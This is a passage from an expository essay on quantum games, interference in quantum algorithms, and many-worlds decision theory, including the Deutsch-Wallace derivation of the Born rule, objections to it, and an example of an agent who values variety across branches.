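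Frąckiewicz's version also has a problem with timing. The referee has to measure both particles together, so the result doesn't exist until the driver has acted on both of them. On a real road, the driver has to decide whether to turn off at the first junction before he can reach the second.

A more general objection comes from van Enk and Pike, in *Classical Rules in Quantum Games*, who discussed the protocol's version of the prisoner's dilemma in 2002. In the ordinary game, two prisoners can each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation. The protocol adds a move Q:

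| | Cooperate | Defect | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Q | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Against either ordinary move, Q counts as defecting and also reverses the other prisoner's choice. If both play Q, they score as if they had both cooperated, and neither gains by switching. But two people could play by this table with pencil and paper. Van Enk and Pike write that "if you change the rules, you change the game." They also find it odd that an interrogator would help the prisoners by giving them entangled particles.

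*When quantum games can be played classically* (2018) defends the objection that quantum games change the rules of the original games, and argues that a proposed counterexample changes them too. *Quantum games* (2018), a review of the field, replies that classical game theory has a long history of similar changes, such as letting a mediator communicate with the players. This history is a good reason to study the new games, but it doesn't make them solutions to the original ones.

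In a later paper, *Nonclassical rules in quantum games* (2020), Frąckiewicz shows that a table with one extra move doesn't capture everything the protocol allows. A player can toss a fair coin to choose between the two ordinary moves, or perform a single quantum operation that has the same effect as the coin against ordinary moves. Against one quantum move, however, the coin leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, while the operation always leads to the same one. This difference comes from interference, which also gives quantum computers their speed.

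### Computing by interference

Quantum theory assigns each possible result an amplitude, a number that can be positive, negative or complex. The probability of the result is the square of the amplitude's size. If a process can reach the same result by several routes, and nothing records which route it took, the routes' amplitudes add and may cancel, which probabilities can't do because they are never negative.

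A coin shaken in a box has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, whether it is shaken once or twice. Some operations on a quantum bit behave differently. If the bit starts as 0, a measurement after one such operation is equally likely to give 0 or 1. But if the operation is applied twice before measuring, the result is always 0, because the two routes to 1 have opposite amplitudes, so they cancel.

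The simplest case of an algorithm by David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa uses this. A program f takes one bit and returns one bit, and the agent wants to know whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. If the agent runs the program once on a classical computer, it learns one of the two values but nothing about whether the other is the same, even if it chooses the input at random.

A quantum computer can run the program once on a combination of both inputs, in such a way that an input's amplitude changes sign if the program returns 1 for it. The operation from the previous example then gives the result 0 an amplitude of

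½[(−1)^f(0) + (−1)^f(1)]

If the two values are equal, the amplitude for outcome 0 is 1 or −1, so the measurement is certain to give 0. If they differ, that amplitude is 0, so the measurement is certain to give 1. Since the answer isn't random in either case, the advantage can't come from randomness.

Other quantum algorithms do give random results. Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers sometimes fails and needs another run. Suppose a safe opens for anyone who enters the prime factors of a certain number, and its contents are worth 100. A quantum computer finds the factors half the time and otherwise produces a useless number. If P(k) is the probability of output k, an agent that enters whatever one run produces has an expected utility of

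Σₖ P(k) EU(enter k) = ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50

This is still an average, and entering the right factors directly is worth 100. An agent with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every possible divisor. It could also simulate any quantum computer by calculating all the amplitudes, so it would gain nothing from owning one. The number of amplitudes doubles with each extra quantum bit, reaching about a quadrillion at 50 bits.

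An agent with limited computing power doesn't know which factors to enter. Suppose each run of the quantum computer lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and checking the output by multiplying lowers it by almost nothing. The agent then needs two runs on average and expects to gain 98. If running the best deterministic program lowers the payoff by 1,000, using it would be worse than leaving the safe shut. Such a gap is plausible because there is no known fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer.

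Giving the classical computer random bits probably wouldn't let it match the quantum computer, since most computer scientists believe that randomness alone doesn't save much time. A quantum computer that found the factors on every run would be worth 99 to the agent instead of 98, so the agent benefits from the machine's speed, and the randomness slightly reduces that benefit. The agent also doesn't need a coin to decide which program to run.

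### When every result happens

On the many-worlds reading of the theory that the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. If the traveller lets a quantum coin choose her flight, one successor takes the fast flight and another takes the slow one. The theory is deterministic, so the coin isn't objectively chancy, even though no successor could have predicted which result she would see.

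It is then unclear what the usual quantum probabilities mean. Each branch has a weight, the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and experiments fit the Born rule, which treats these weights as probabilities. But if a result with weight 0.1 is certain to occur in some branch, we need a reason to care about it less than a result with weight 0.9.

Deutsch suggested in 1999 that decision theory explains why branch weights should be treated as probabilities. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2009) developed the idea into a proof that a rational agent who knows a branch's weight must act as if the weight were a probability.

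The argument starts with two branches of equal weight, one where a particle's spin is up and one where it is down. One bet pays a prize if the spin is up, and another pays the same prize if it is down. If someone erases all record of the spin after paying out, both bets lead to the same quantum state, with the prize in one branch and nothing in the other. If the agent cares only about prizes, and her preferences depend only on the quantum state, she must value the bets equally. The two branches therefore count equally in her decisions. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) stresses that Deutsch's version of the argument needs her preferences to depend on the quantum state alone, with no hidden variables.

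Now suppose the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Another measurement, which the agent doesn't care about, can split the heavier branch into two branches with weight 1/3 each. By the same reasoning, the three branches count equally. If the extra split makes no difference to the agent, the heavier branch must have counted twice as much as the lighter one. This method works for all weights that are fractions, and an assumption of continuity covers the rest.

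If branch i has weight wᵢ and utility Uᵢ, the value of an act is

Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ

This has the same form as expected utility, so the proof that a fixed choice is enough still applies. A quantum coin that puts equally weighted successors on the traveller's two flights is worth 0.55 to her, the same as an ordinary coin.

### Disputes over the weights

Critics say the argument is circular. One version relies on "equivalence", the assumption that an agent is indifferent between two bets that give each prize the same total weight. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) says that equivalence restates the Born rule, and that the argument would be worthwhile only if equivalence were easier to justify than the rule.

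Splitting the heavier branch is meant to provide that justification, but it works only if the agent doesn't care about extra splits. An agent who counted branches equally would care, because the split raises the heavier outcome's share from one branch in two to two in three. Supporters answer that the number of branches isn't well defined, because small interactions cause splits all the time. That is a good reason not to count branches, but it doesn't show that agents should use the weights instead.

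*Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (2019) accepts that the Born rule follows from Wallace's axioms but finds them neither self-evident nor well enough motivated. An earlier defence of Deutsch, *Everettian Rationality*, acknowledges that the argument needs some justification for treating branching as a kind of uncertainty. An agent who knows that all her successors will exist may ask what she is uncertain about. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) lists many others who remain unconvinced, some because they think other ways of choosing are just as rational.

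The weights can also be derived without decision theory. According to the second part of this analysis, published in 2018, a theorem by the mathematician Andrew Gleason implies the Born rule if a branch's probability doesn't depend on which other branches accompany it. An agent may accept this about probability and still care about how the branches compare with one another.

*Has the Born rule been proven?* (2009) describes an agent who would rather have successors who receive $2 and $3, with equal weights, than successors who receive $1 and $4. Both options have the same average value for him, so ordinary risk aversion can't explain the preference. He dislikes inequality between his successors. If only one of the two payments happened, there would be no such inequality. On the many-worlds reading both happen, so the inequality is real and his preference is harder to dismiss as irrational.

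### Valuing variety

An agent might instead want her successors to lead different lives. Suppose a woman can become a composer, which she values at 10, or a doctor, which she values at 9. She also gives a bonus of 8w(1 − w) to a set of branches in which both lives occur, where w is the total weight of the branches in which she is a composer. The whole set is then worth

10w + 9(1 − w) + 8w(1 − w) = 9 + 9w − 8w²

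The w² term makes her utility nonlinear in branch weight, so the averaging step in the proof fails. Becoming a composer in every branch is worth 10, and becoming a doctor in every branch is worth 9. A quantum device that sets w to 9/16 is worth about 11.53.

A computed coin wouldn't give her this gain. A digit of pi is the same in every branch, and so is the output of a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed. Whatever the digit, all her successors would have the same career, and the value would be at most 10. She needs a source whose results differ between branches containing copies of her with a shared past. A pseudorandom generator would work if a new quantum measurement supplied its seed. A tossed coin might also work, but only if quantum effects too small to see make it land differently in different branches.

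She is still an expected-utility maximiser if we treat the whole set of branches as a single outcome. Using the device with weight 9/16 is then a fixed choice, and she would gain nothing by tossing an ordinary coin to decide whether to make it. Unlike the cookie guest, who only had to convince his host that he had tossed a coin, she needs a real quantum device. A fake one wouldn't produce the variety she wants, even if she believed it was real.

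Her successors may not stick to the plan. A successor assigned to become a doctor might care only about her own future branches, and would then prefer to become a composer or to use the device again. Wallace's axioms exclude this conflict by requiring an agent's preferences to agree with those of her successors. If the successor still cares about all the branches, she has a reason to become a doctor, because if every would-be doctor switched, w would rise to 1 and the value of the whole set would fall from 11.53 to 10.

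The gain also depends on how much variety the branches already have. The woman's past has branched many times, so other versions of her may already be doctors. If she counts those branches too, a new split adds less. If she counts only her own future branches, she needs a new measurement. A quantum seed from last year won't help, because all her future branches share it.

Finally, she may doubt that the other branches exist. Suppose she gives the many-worlds reading a probability c, and thinks that otherwise only one result happens and there is no bonus for variety. The device is then worth

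9 + w + 8cw(1 − w)

If c is 1/8 or less, the best weight is w = 1, so she should become a composer without using the device. If c is 0.2, the best weight is about 0.81, but using the device is worth only about 0.06 more to her than becoming a composer outright.
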